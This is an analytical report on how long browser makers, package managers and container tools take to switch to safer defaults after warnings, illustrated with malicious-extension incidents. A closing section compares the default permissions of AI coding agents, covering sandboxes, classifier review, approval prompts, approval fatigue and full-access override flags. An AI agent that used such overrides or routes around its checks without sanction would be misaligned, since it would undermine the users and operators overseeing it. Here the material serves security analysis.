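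*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) points out two limits on what an attacker can do by taking over an extension. Extensions can't directly read one another's data, and the attacker gets only the permissions the extension already has. The second limit helps a lot if the extension works on a single website, but very little if it works on all of them.

The user approves an extension once, and the browser then installs each new version automatically. This delivers security fixes quickly, but the approval also passes to anyone who later gains control of the extension, by buying it or by breaking into the developer's account. Pantelaios and Kapravelos's collection of malicious extensions includes The Great Suspender, a tool for unloading unused tabs. Its developer sold it in 2020, and reports later implicated it in data theft.

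An attacker can also publish a useful extension and make it malicious later with an update. A group that the security firm Koi named ShadyPanda did this for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes five extensions that worked normally from 2018 until an update in mid-2024. After that, they fetched new JavaScript every hour, logged the websites people visited and sent out their browsing histories. These five had 300,000 users. Another five, for Microsoft's Edge browser, had 4 million, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025). The group acquired some of its extensions from others, if Briefly's *A Browser Extension Risk Guide After the ShadyPanda Campaign* is right.

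### Closing the routes into the browser

In the early 2010s, the main complaint about browser extensions was that some were installed without the user's approval. A Windows program could include a companion extension, which Chrome would ask the user whether to install, but malware began bypassing this prompt. Google could do little about the resulting extensions because they weren't in its Chrome Web Store. On 7 November 2013, *Protecting Windows users from malicious extensions* (Kay, 2013) announced that Chrome on Windows would accept only extensions from the store, starting the following January.

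Enforcement began on 27 May 2014, according to *Protecting Chrome users from malicious extensions* (Kay, 2014). Chrome also disabled extensions that people had already installed from outside the Chrome Web Store, and users could not turn them back on. *Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions* (Leichtling, 2015) reported that requests for help with removing unwanted extensions fell by 75% over the following year. The drop is large, though the figure is Google's own and counts requests rather than infections.

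Google had exempted the developer channel, an early-release version of Chrome, so that programmers could avoid the rule, but malware began moving ordinary users onto that channel. Google ended the exemption on 13 May 2015 and extended the rule to Macs in July. Developers can still load extensions they are working on, and companies can install their own by policy.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had the same problem. Only two add-ons on its website had more than 3 million users, while many tens of millions of people had add-ons from elsewhere that they had never knowingly accepted. But Mozilla thought Chrome's rule went too far. Mozilla's *Introducing Extension Signing* (10 February 2015) proposed letting publishers keep distributing add-ons from their own sites if they first sent them to Mozilla for an automated check. Firefox would install only add-ons that Mozilla had signed.

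Many commenters on the announcement wanted a way to turn the rule off. Some had written extensions for their own use, and others relied on updates that Mozilla was slow to review. Several accused Mozilla of building a walled garden like Apple's. Mozilla replied in *The Case for Extension Signing* (2015) that wherever it stored such a setting on the computer, an unwanted program could change it too. The program's maker could then say the user had agreed to this deep in the licence terms. If the rule was built into Firefox, the program would have to alter Firefox itself, and Mozilla hoped antivirus companies would treat that as an attack.

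This is a strong argument, and it applies to any protection that other software on the same machine can switch off. Mozilla still gave people time. Firefox 40 to 42 only warned about unsigned add-ons, as Mozilla's *Add-ons/Extension Signing* records. Firefox 43, released on 15 December 2015, blocked them but let users allow them through a hidden preference. Mozilla (2016) had planned to remove the preference in Firefox 44, then moved the date to Firefox 46. The removal slipped twice more, and Mozilla's *Add-on signing in Firefox* gives Firefox 48 (2 August 2016) as the first ordinary version with no override. People who need unsigned add-ons can use special editions of Firefox.

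Chrome had yet to close one route, inline installation, which since 2011 had let websites offer extensions from Google's store through a button on their own pages. Google had recommended this method to developers when it blocked other sources in 2014. Chromium Blog's *Protecting users from deceptive inline installation* (2015) describes how deceptive sites also used it, with advertisements that looked like software updates.

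Google at first disabled the inline install button only for extensions linked to deceptive sites. According to Chromium Blog's *Further protecting users from deceptive or confusing inline installation* (2018), this cut complaints by 65%, and fewer than 3% of extensions still used such tactics. Google still received large numbers of complaints, and five months later it announced the end of inline installation for all extensions (Chromium Blog, 2018). New extensions lost it on 12 June 2018 and existing ones on 12 September. The button now opens the extension's page in the store, where people can read the description and reviews before deciding.

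| Date to record | Chrome: extensions from outside the store | Firefox: unsigned extensions | Chrome: inline installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First authoritative warning | 7 November 2013 at the latest | 10 February 2015 at the latest | 6 August 2015 at the latest |
| First serious attack | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| First opt-in protection | Not established | Not established | Not established |
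| First rival with a protective default | Not established | 27 May 2014 (Chrome) | Not established |
| Protective default in that browser | 27 May 2014 on Windows | 15 December 2015 | 12 September 2018 |
| Users can no longer easily switch it off | 13 May 2015 on Windows | 2 August 2016 | 12 September 2018 |

The warning lags are under 7 months for Chrome's store rule, 10 months for Firefox and just over 3 years for inline installation. For the first two, the earliest warning is the browser maker's own announcement of the fix, so the figures mostly measure how long the rollout took. They are minimums and probably far too low. The attack dates are missing because the browser makers described injected advertisements, tracking and changed settings in general, without documenting a particular theft.

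Unlike the restrictions on Office macros and npm's install scripts, these three protections gave ordinary users no easy way to override them. This was workable partly because a blocked publisher could still submit its extension to the store, or to Mozilla for signing, and its users would notice little.

### Per-site access stays optional

In *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default* (2018), Google acknowledged that letting extensions automatically read and change data on websites had led to a lot of misuse, some of it malicious. Starting with Chrome 70, released in October 2018, users could restrict an approved extension to a list of sites or make it wait for a click before it could see the current page.

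Despite the post's title, this protection was opt-in. An extension that requested access to all sites still got it unless the user changed the extension's settings. Google said it would keep working towards more user control, but it didn't make per-site access the default, probably because that would make some extensions less useful. A password manager would annoy users by needing a click on every new site, and an ad blocker would let ads load before the user clicked.

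In the same post, Google tightened the rules for publishers. It banned obfuscated code, which is code deliberately made hard to read. Over 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions that Google blocked contained such code. Google also promised closer review of extensions with powerful permissions, required developers to use two-factor login from 2019, and announced a new version of the extension system, Manifest V3.

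### Manifest V3 and fetched code

Under the old system, Manifest V2, an extension could download JavaScript from its publisher's server and run it. A store reviewer might approve a harmless package that later downloaded harmful code. Manifest V3 allows an extension to run only the code in its own package, and it restricts functions that run text as code. An attacker who wants to change the code has to submit an update, which gives the store another chance to catch the harmful code.

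Google had intended to introduce Manifest V3 in 2019 and later planned to replace Manifest V2 by January 2023. Pantelaios and Kapravelos found that fewer than 5% of extensions had switched before Google paused the plan, and that more than 3,100 had switched and then gone back. Google restarted the transition in November 2023 with *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3*.

Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* gives the dates that followed:

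- January 2022: the store stopped accepting new public extensions that used V2.
- 3 June 2024: test versions of Chrome began warning people who had V2 extensions.
- 9 October 2024: Google announced that the ordinary version would begin disabling them, though users could turn them back on for a time.
- 31 March 2025: V2 extensions were off by default for everyone.
- 24 July 2025: users could no longer turn them back on.
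- 31 August 2026: the store removed those that remained.

| Date to record | Chrome: access to every site | Chrome: code fetched after review |
|---|---|---|
| First authoritative warning | 1 October 2018 at the latest | 1 October 2018 at the latest |
| First serious attack | Mid-2024 at the latest (ShadyPanda) | Mid-2024 at the latest (ShadyPanda) |
| First opt-in protection | October 2018 | Not established |
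| First rival with a protective default | Not established | Not established |
| Protective default in the dominant tool | Not reached | January 2022 for new extensions; October 2024 for existing ones |
| Users can no longer easily switch it off | Not reached | 24 July 2025 |

The warning lag for fetched code is 6 years, measured to when Chrome began disabling existing extensions. For access to every site, it is more than 8 years so far. The attack dates are too late to give useful incident lags. Pantelaios and Kapravelos drew on seven years of reports about malicious extensions, including some that stole data and login details, so the first serious attack probably came well before 2024.

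### The dispute over ad blockers

The most disputed change in Manifest V3 was to how extensions block web requests. In V2, an ad blocker could make Chrome hold each request for a picture, script or page until the extension allowed or blocked it. V3 removes this ability from most extensions. Instead, an extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them itself.

Google defends Manifest V3 as better for security, privacy and speed, for example in *Manifest V2 phase-out begins*. An extension that gives Chrome blocking rules can block a request without seeing it, so in principle it needs less access to the user's browsing, and Chrome doesn't have to wait for the extension's answer.

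Developers of ad blockers objected that a fixed list can't do everything a program can. V3 restricts the kinds and numbers of rules, and Pantelaios and Kapravelos note that privacy tools have to keep more of their blocklists inside the extension and so update it more often. Advertisers change their addresses often, so a list that arrives late blocks less. Digital-rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, added that Google has a conflict of interest because it runs both the dominant browser and one of the largest advertising businesses. They also doubted the security benefit, because an extension can still watch requests and read pages, which is what most malicious extensions are built to do.

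Outsiders can't establish Google's motives. Firefox adopted V3 but kept the blocking power, so a browser can use the new system without weakening ad blockers in this way. Google did make changes in response to developers. Andrey Meshkov, chief technology officer of the ad blocker AdGuard, said he was hopeful about the new system, though his statement appeared in Google's own post.

The full version of uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, depended on V2. Some users kept it running with leftover settings until Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, began removing those settings in mid-2026, as *Dropping Manifest V2 Extensions* (2026) records. Opera had promised in 2024 to support V2 for longer, but Neowin's *Google Chrome is killing all uBlock Origin bypasses* quotes a message in which Opera told developers to move to V3 because Chromium was dropping V2. Firefox still supports V2,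 according to Android Authority.

The argument also seems to have delayed the ban on fetched code, which was the easiest part of V3 to defend. Google bundled the ban with the change to blocking, then paused the whole package when developers objected. Existing extensions could still fetch code for about 21 months after the original deadline. Google might have got the ban through sooner by proposing it separately, although some developers had complained about the ban too.

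### Did malicious extensions decline?

Pantelaios and Kapravelos tried to test the security claim by automatically converting 517 malicious V2 extensions to V3, running them in a browser and checking whether they still contacted known malicious addresses. Only 154 (29.8%) did. After a small change to the manifest let the extensions load outside scripts by another route, 290 (56%) did.

The first figure overstates V3's protection. Automatic conversion breaks harmless extensions just as easily, as the researchers note, so many of the failures show only that old code needs rewriting, which an attacker would do. The second figure is a better measure, but it also comes from extensions that weren't designed for V3.

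No before-and-after count of malicious extensions is available, so a decline remains possible. But attackers clearly adapted. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) found attackers misusing functions and settings that V3 still allows. One such extension, which Microsoft (2026) described in June, imitated the AI search service Perplexity. Without needing to fetch any code, it used an official setting to replace the browser's search engine and then sent everything people typed in the address bar through another server.

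### Cyberhaven

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking company data, and part of it is a Chrome extension. On 24 December 2024 one of its developers received an email that pretended to concern the store's rules. Cyberhaven (2024) describes what happened next:

1. The link led to a genuine Google page, which asked the developer to give an application called "Privacy Policy Extension" access to the account.
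2. The developer agreed. Google didn't ask for a second factor, although the account had two-factor login and Google's Advanced Protection, the strongest setting it offers.
3. The attacker used the new access to upload a copy of Cyberhaven's extension with malicious code added.
4. The store reviewed the new version and approved it.
5. Chrome installed it automatically for some of Cyberhaven's customers.

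The attacker got access without the developer's password because the developer granted access to an application. Two-factor login protects only logging in, so it did not stop this. An npm token similarly lets a program publish without a person present.

The added code contacted the attacker's server for a list of websites to target. On the machines Cyberhaven examined, the target was Facebook. The code copied the user's access token, cookies and advertising account details, and watched for QR codes that might help it get past further login checks. Manifest V3's ban on remotely hosted code wouldn't necessarily stop this method, because the list is data and the code that used it was already in the package.

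The malicious version was active for just over 25 hours, from 1:32 on 25 December to 2:50 the next morning (UTC), according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions targeted by hackers to steal user passwords*. SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) gave an early count of the people exposed. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton later identified over 30 other extensions that the same campaign may have compromised, with more than 2.6 million users between them.

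### Larger cases in 2025 and 2026

In most of the biggest cases since then, the operators published the extensions themselves, and the store accepted them, so no stolen account was needed. In February 2025 the security team at GitLab, a code-hosting service, found a group of screen-capture tools, ad blockers and similar extensions that hijacked browsing for advertising fraud. Cyber Security News' *16 Malicious Chrome Extensions Infected Over 3.2 Million Users* points out that removing them from the store did not remove them from people's browsers. In July, Malwarebytes' *Millions of people spied on by malicious browser extensions* (2025) described another group that had good reviews and verification badges before updates made some of them malicious.

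In the largest cases, it is less clear what counts as "malicious". In February 2026 a researcher analysed network traffic and found 287 extensions that sent out browsing histories or search results. Some sent the data to collection servers, while others merely exposed it on unsecured networks, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data*. ThaiCERT's *Over 300 Chrome Extensions Found Secretly Harvesting User Data* (2026) reports that at least 153 began sending data as soon as the user installed them. It also mentions advanced obfuscation, which Google had banned more than seven years earlier. Another 82 extensions sold personal data and disclosed this in their privacy policies. ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2026) notes that many users accept such policies without reading them carefully.

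In August, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) reported a smaller but more damaging group of extensions that stole cryptocurrency and passwords. The largest case with a reported user count came in October. *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, 2026) described extensions that redirected searches and earned referral payments from Yahoo and Bing. *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users* (Arntz, 2026) explains that many of them posed as PDF or search tools and that their operators could see users' searches.

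| Reported | Extensions | Users | Defence they got past | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Cyberhaven and over 30 others | 2.6 million, possibly exposed | Two-factor login and store review (Cyberhaven) | Cyberhaven |
| February 2025 | 16 | 3.2 million | Store review | Cyber Security News |
| July 2025 | 18 | Over 2 million installs | Store review and badges | Malwarebytes |
| December 2025 | 10 (ShadyPanda) | 4.3 million | Store review and years of good behaviour | Security Boulevard |
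| February 2026 | Over 300 | 37.4 million downloads | Store review | ThaiCERT |
| April 2026 | 82 | 6.5 million | The user's consent | ThaiCERT |
| August 2026 | 19 | 80,000 | Store review | TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) |
| October 2026 | 319 | 13.4 million | Store review | Tuckner |

These numbers are hard to compare. One person may have several of the extensions, download counts can include people who no longer use them, and a hijacked search does far less harm than a stolen wallet. The numbers also depend on what researchers looked for, so the larger totals in 2026 don't prove that the problem grew.

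Malware also still installs browser extensions without the user's permission. *Sneaky malware can force rogue extensions onto Chrome and Edge* (Cubbins, 2026) reported a September operation that did this to steal passwords and bank logins. Mozilla partly anticipated this in 2015, when it predicted that a few attackers would tamper with the browser itself.

### Approving software that changes

Store review and user approval both cover software as it is at one moment, but an extension may go through hundreds of versions. Agent add-ons that change after approval have the same weakness. Asking the user to approve every update would cause approval fatigue, as with npm's install scripts.

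Manifest V3 at least ensures that new code passes through the store, but the review would still have to detect what had changed. *You've Changed*, a 2020 paper that Kapravelos co-wrote, proposed finding malicious extensions by comparing each version with the one before. This method looks well suited to Cyberhaven's case, because the attacker had altered one file of a clean version and added another, but the store approved the update.

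A waiting period for extension updates, like those for packages, could also help. A one-day wait would have shortened the exposure of Cyberhaven's customers from 25 hours to a little over one, and Dependabot's three-day wait would have prevented it. Neither would have made much difference against ShadyPanda, whose hostile updates went unreported for more than a year.

Cyberhaven decided to rely less on Chrome's store. It complained that the store offered few security controls and didn't let the company sign its own extension, so anyone with publishing access could replace it. The company planned to host the extension on its own servers, have its desktop software check each copy, and let customers decide when to update. Only a business can easily do this, through the exemption for company policies that Google has kept since 2014. Other users still depend on the store as their main protection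 against malicious extensions, even though it also delivers those extensions to them.

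## What the timelines have in common

Eleven changes of default have dates good enough to compare. Seven are complete and four are still pending, with the pending lags measured to 5 December 2026. In the table, a dash means no usable date or lag is established, "No" means the change hasn't happened, and a plus sign marks a lag that is still growing. The Firefox row measures Mozilla's own default, because Firefox was not the dominant browser.

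| Case | Warning | Serious attack | Opt-in | Rival's default | Default | Hard to switch off | Warning lag (years) | Incident lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: unsigned extensions | Feb 2015 | – | – | May 2014 | Dec 2015 | Aug 2016 | 0.8 | – |
| Chrome: extensions from outside the store | Dec 2012 | – | – | – | May 2014 | May 2015 | 1.4 | – |
| Docker: system-call filter | June 2014 | – | – | – | Feb 2016 | No | 1.6 | – |
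| Chrome: inline installation | Aug 2015 | – | – | – | Sept 2018 | Sept 2018 | 3.1 | – |
| Chrome: code fetched after review | Oct 2018 | Mid-2024 | – | – | Oct 2024 | July 2025 | 6.0 | – |
| npm: install scripts | Mar 2016 | July 2018 | Mar 2016 | Mid-2024 | July 2026 | No | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Office: macros | Mar 1999 | Mar 1999 | Mar 2016 | – | July 2022 | No | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Chrome: access to every site | Oct 2018 | Mid-2024 | Oct 2018 | – | No | No | 8.2+ | – |
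| Docker: where images come from | May 2018 | May 2018 | 2015 | – | No | No | 8.6+ | 8.6+ |
| Piped web scripts | Apr 2016 | Jan 2021 | Sept 2015 | – | No | No | 10.6+ | 5.8+ |
| Docker: root's identity on the host | June 2014 | – | Feb 2016 | – | No | No | 12.5+ | – |

Most of the warning and attack dates are the latest possible ones, so the true lags may be longer. For example, Google announced Chrome's store rule in November 2013, but *Google blocks silent Chrome extension installation* (Santander Pelaez, 2012) had already reported that Chrome 25 would stop programs from adding extensions without the user's consent. That report moves the warning back by almost a year. It also mentioned an extension that had put advertisements into Wikimedia's pages in May 2012, but this doesn't count as a serious attack because it involved no documented theft, lost data or interrupted work. For npm, ESLint's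 *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018) makes the attack date firmer, since the malicious code sent the attacker a file that typically holds publishing tokens.

### Medians and ranges

The seven completed changes took between 0.8 and 23.3 years from the warning, with a median of 3.1 years. That median is far too optimistic a guide to the next case, because each of the four unfinished cases has already lasted more than eight years.

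The median of all eleven lags is the sixth-shortest. The five shortest are for completed changes, and the longest of those took 6.0 years. The sixth would be 8.2 years if Google restricted access to every site tomorrow, or npm's 10.3 years if none of the four unfinished defaults ever changed. The median therefore lies between 8.2 and 10.3 years, about three times the median for completed changes alone.

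Only four cases have a usable incident lag. Two of those lags are complete, at 8.0 and 23.3 years, and a median of two numbers is of little use for forecasting. Two Chrome rows have an attack date but no incident lag, because the first serious attack probably came years before the one in the table.

### From lags to a yearly rate

Unfinished cases can also enter the calculation through the time they have spent waiting. Each case contributes its years of exposure, from the warning to the change or, if there was no change, to today. Dividing the number of changes by the total exposure gives a yearly rate:

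7 ÷ (46.5 + 39.9) = 7 ÷ 86.4 ≈ 0.081 changes per year.

The completed cases account for 46.5 years and the unfinished ones for 39.9. If the rate *r* stays constant, the chance that a default changes within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), which is 15% for two years (1 − e^(−0.162)) and 33% for five.

| Version of the calculation | Changes ÷ years | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven cases | 7 ÷ 86.4 | 15% |
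| Without the four unfinished cases | 7 ÷ 46.5 | 26% |
| Without Office | 6 ÷ 63.1 | 17% |
| Without Firefox | 6 ÷ 85.6 | 13% |
| Office counted from the return of macro malware, about 2014 | 7 ÷ 71.1 | 18% |
| Office counted as changed by Word 2000 | 7 ÷ 64 | 20% |
| npm counted as unfinished | 6 ÷ 86.8 | 13% |
| Browsers only | 4 ÷ 19.5 | 34% |
| Everything except browsers | 3 ÷ 66.9 | 9% |
| Exposure counted from the first serious attack | 2 ÷ 45.7 | 8% |

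npm's move to a stricter default is arguably unfinished. WordPress's move to npm 12 is on hold, according to a proposed code change that would have the project use Node.js 24.20, which comes with npm 11.19. Developers who use that bundled copy still get the old default, though the proposal would turn on npm's stricter settings for WordPress's own code.

Dropping or redating a single case moves the two-year figure by about five points at most. The choice of reference class matters much more, since the figure is 34% for browsers and 9% for everything else. That gap probably overstates how much faster browser makers are than other companies. For several of their changes, the earliest known warning came from the browser maker itself when it was already preparing a fix, which makes the lag look short.

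The estimate also rests on only seven changes. Even if the cases were independent, a 95% interval for the two-year chance would run from 6% to 28%. They aren't independent, because four rows concern Chrome and some of Google's changes followed from earlier ones.

A constant rate doesn't fit well either. In the first four years after a warning, the table has 4 changes in 35 years of exposure, or 11% a year. After that it has 3 changes in 51 years, or 6% a year. The defaults that are easy to change probably change first, leaving the difficult ones. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a default could start from about a 20% chance of change over two years if the warning is recent, and about 11% if it is old.

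### Why some defaults changed quickly

In all seven completed cases, one organisation controlled the default, whereas nobody controls every part of a piped command. But a change isn't necessarily quick when few parties are involved. Google alone decides what extensions may read in Chrome, as Docker does what root means in its containers, and neither has changed its default. Bun's maintainers could block strangers' install scripts on their own, but *Bun v1.2.23* (Sumner, 2025) still lists `curl` piped into `bash` first among the ways to install Bun. Removing that command would protect only people installing Bun.

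The fast and slow changes differ most clearly in how much working software they could break. All four changes that took less than four years broke little. Docker's filter allowed most system calls. As Kay told publishers affected by Chrome's store rule, they could move their extensions to the store and even keep them out of its public listings. The slower changes to macros, install scripts and Manifest V2 all threatened software that people relied on. Kubernetes is an exception, because it left a filter much like Docker's switched off even though the filter would have affected few programs.

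It is easier to judge how much a stricter default breaks afterwards than in advance. npm's successful 2026 proposal, *Make install scripts opt-in*, lists the number of popular packages that still needed install scripts as an open question. The maintainers had good reasons to expect little breakage when they accepted it, but they had no current count.

A substitute matters mainly because a good one reduces breakage. Packages such as Sharp and Rollup had moved to precompiled versions by 2026, so blocking their scripts broke nothing. A poor substitute doesn't help much. For years, user namespaces could protect the host from a container's root account, but they made large disks slow to attach. The Kubernetes project now says that this step is instant and that container images need no changes. If breakage was the main obstacle, Kubernetes should become much more likely to turn user namespaces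 on by default in the next few years. Whether it does will be a useful test of this explanation.

Large outbreaks of self-spreading attacks did not lead to quick changes in defaults. Only Office and npm suffered such outbreaks, and they have the two longest completed lags. npm kept its default after Shai-Hulud and through a second outbreak in November 2025, which compromised almost 500 packages according to *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (New Zealand NCSC, 2025). GitHub's proposal came only after the attack on axios, which was not a worm. An outbreak quickly makes the harm visible, but the software that a stricter default would break still has to be fixed.

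The last explanation is that companies act sooner when they bear the loss themselves. Unwanted extensions were a leading cause of complaints from Chrome's Windows users, so Google bore part of the loss through customer support. When an install script stole a cloud key, the key's owner paid the bill. This explanation fits most of the table, but so does breakage, and eleven cases are too few to separate the two. Docker's filter is weak evidence that breakage matters more, because Docker added it without any known loss to itself or its users.

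### A decision rule

These explanations fit into one rule: a default-setter switches when the incident losses and reputational cost it expects to bear exceed the cost of breakage and lost users. In symbols, it switches when

*sH* + *R* > *B* + *U*,

where *H* is the harm to everyone from the old default, *s* is the share of it that falls on the default-setter, *R* is the cost to its reputation, *B* is the cost of breakage and *U* is the cost of users leaving. All of these are expectations over the same period.

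Suppose a weak default does $40 million of harm, of which the company bears 5%, or $2 million, and damage to its reputation costs it another $1 million. A stricter default would cost it $4 million in breakage and $2 million in lost users. Keeping the old default therefore costs the company $3 million and switching costs $6 million, so it doesn't switch, even though its users would be far better off if it did. It would switch if the harm tripled, because keeping the old default would then cost it $7 million. It would also switch if breakage fell to $2 million and no users left, even without a new attack.

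npm's history looks like the rule at work. In 2016 npm put the risk of worms low partly because it expected a worm's unusual rate of publishing to set off alarms. Shai-Hulud showed that this expectation was too hopeful. Breakage had fallen by 2026, and so had the danger of losing users. npm's proposal dates Yarn's block on install scripts to 2020, but Yarn made it the default only in version 4.14, on 17 April 2026. By July, a developer annoyed by npm 12 had no major rival with a laxer default to move to.

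A company can also keep *R* low by documenting a danger. When Krahmer's program broke out of Docker containers in 2014, a Red Hat analyst found that it also worked against the default settings of libvirt, another tool for running isolated programs. Jorm passed on the analyst's conclusion that libvirt didn't need an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because its weak default was "well documented". npm similarly confirmed in 2016 that install scripts worked as intended.

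Economists of security have long studied the share *s*. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compares American banks, which had to prove that a customer who disputed a cash machine withdrawal was wrong, with British banks, where the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security. Anderson also argued that companies racing to win a market neglect security at first, because strict rules put off the developers they need, and add it once they have won. Permissive early defaults are therefore likely even at companies that understand the danger.

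The rule's obvious weakness is that anyone can explain a delay afterwards by saying that *B* must have been high. It is useful for forecasting only if the forecaster estimates the terms beforehand, from complaints, compatibility tests and rivals' defaults. Companies get these estimates wrong too. Microsoft withdrew its macro block for three weeks after learning from users what the block had broken.

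### Why a warning often comes first

A warning is much easier to introduce as a default than a block, because every program still works for anyone who clicks past it. It also shifts the decision, and some of the blame, to the user. How much it protects users depends heavily on whether they read it.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, Android showed the whole list before installation, when the user had already decided to get the app.

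Browser warnings can be more effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports on more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through no more than about a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings. They clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption certificate, but only 33% of Firefox's. Several differences between the browsers could explain this gap. For example, Firefox remembered a user's exceptions, while Chrome showed the warning again.

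Prompts can be useful, and they work better when they are rare and usually right. Apple designed its alert on pasted commands roughly this way. When a risky feature also has frequent ordinary uses, as macros did, a warning mostly delays the eventual block.

### Patterns and their exceptions

npm's smaller rivals, which had fewer users to upset, tightened their defaults first. pnpm's change still involved what Socket called trade-offs in convenience and compatibility. Bun limited the disruption by trusting about 400 packages from the start, so an attacker who takes over one of them can reach every Bun user. But npm is the main evidence that smaller rivals move first. Chrome restricted outside extensions before Firefox did, and Docker had its filter long before Kubernetes proposed one as a default. A rival's change shows that a stricter default is workable, but it doesn't reliably show when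 the dominant tool will adopt one.

An announcement predicts the timing of a new default much better. The default followed a dated announcement by one month for npm, three for inline installation, under six for Office, under seven for Chrome's store rule, ten for Firefox and six years for Manifest V3. Five of these six changes therefore arrived within a year, usually after warnings or previews, though often late. Mozilla, for example, first planned to block unsigned add-ons in Firefox 41, two versions before it did (gHacks, *Mozilla postpones Firefox add-on signing enforcement*). This count omits plans that companies quietly dropped, so five in six is too high as a probability, but it is still far above the 8% a year that the table gives for a default with no announcement.

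Some recent options also became defaults quickly. In February 2026, GitHub added an option to npm to refuse packages fetched from Git, and it became the default less than five months later. Yarn added an optional waiting period in September 2025, and the University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* now lists three days as the default. The guide still tells developers to set the wait explicitly, because older versions of Yarn behave differently. These cases suggest that package managers have tightened their defaults faster since the attacks of 2025, but npm's waiting period is still off by default.

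Users can override most of the new defaults. npm has an option called `--dangerously-allow-all-scripts`, and Docker lets users turn its filter off. Allowing an override lowers *B* and *U*, so the stricter default can arrive sooner. Browser makers removed their overrides because malware could use them, as it did when it moved Chrome users to the developer channel, which was exempt. All four completed changes that users can no longer easily reverse are in browsers. A forecast should therefore treat the move to a stricter default and the removal of the permissive option as separate events.

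Attackers often respond to a restriction by switching methods, which can lead to the next restriction. Chrome 25 stopped silent extension installation, malware bypassed the new prompt, and Google introduced the store rule. Deceptive websites then exploited inline installation until Google closed that too. Attackers also moved from macros to shortcut files and disk images. Evidence of a similar shift is still thin for npm, and nobody has documented one after Docker's filter.

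### The cases that nobody counted

People write histories of defaults that changed, usually after a famous attack. A weak default that has stayed the same for fifteen years gets little coverage, so a table built from well-known stories will overstate the rate at which defaults tighten.

Python's pip and Rust's Cargo are two such cases. Both can still run package code during installation or building, about 14 and 8 years, respectively, after people asked their developers to prevent or contain it. Adding them to the table as unfinished cases lowers the two-year chance from 15% to 12%.

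There is also a bias in the other direction, because fixes made before any public warning attract little attention. Docker switched to a short list of allowed capabilities about three weeks before Krahmer published the breakout, so its warning lag is negative and it has no row in the table. Small changes are also easy to miss, and counting npm's block on Git packages separately would raise the two-year chance to 17%. Nobody has a complete list of either kind. A table of every default in widely used developer tools, including those without a known attack, would improve the estimate more than better dates for these eleven.

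## What AI agents may do by default

Codex defaults to a sandbox and Claude Code defaults to classifier review, so a developer who installs both gets quite different permissions for the same job.

### Current defaults

The table describes a new interactive session on the user's own machine. The Claude Code column is based on Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, and the Codex column on OpenAI's guide from June. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language page from September, recommends the same starting mode.

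| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Almost anywhere, with a question the first time it leaves the project folder | Almost anywhere |
| Writing files | Freely in the project folder; a classifier reviews most other writes | Freely in the project folder; asks before writing elsewhere |
| Shell commands | A classifier reviews most commands that do more than read | Run without asking inside the sandbox |
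| Network | No fixed limit; a classifier reviews most commands that use it | Off for commands; asks before using it |
| Sandbox | Off | On |
| Who approves exceptions | The classifier, then the user after repeated blocks | The user |
| How to get full access | Start with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and accept a warning | Start with `--yolo`, or enable the mode in the desktop app's settings and then select it |

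Some users get stricter settings. Organisations that set up Claude Code for American health-privacy rules still start with approval prompts, and Codex recommends read-only access for folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo. Claude Code also ignores requests for classifier review or full access in a project's own settings files, so a stranger's project can't loosen permissions for the people who open it.

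GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI are the best-known alternatives. In late 2025, Gemini CLI and Copilot's agent mode in the VS Code editor required the user's approval before running most shell commands. Cursor on Macs ran unfamiliar commands in a sandbox with no internet access. These products change quickly, so those year-old settings are a poor guide to what the three tools allow now.

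### Approval prompts

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. A command went through these steps:

1. The model proposes a command, such as `rm -rf build`, which deletes a folder.
2. The harness checks whether the user has already set a rule for such commands.
3. If there is no rule, the harness shows the command and waits.
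4. The user refuses, approves the command once, or tells the harness not to ask about such commands again.
5. An approved command runs with all the user's rights.

Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers, who could read shell commands and already installed strangers' packages several times a week. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic has since reported that users approve 93% of prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

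A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. Even OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic says Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. That figure is more telling, though a plan also gives users more to disagree with.

Users' standing rules are better evidence that prompts wear people down. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had allowed Claude Code to run any shell command without asking. Another 43% had allowed any command that starts with the name of an interpreter such as `python`. Such a rule is broader than it looks, because an agent allowed to run any Python program can do almost anything, including deleting files and sending data over the network. The share of users with at least one standing rule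 for shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

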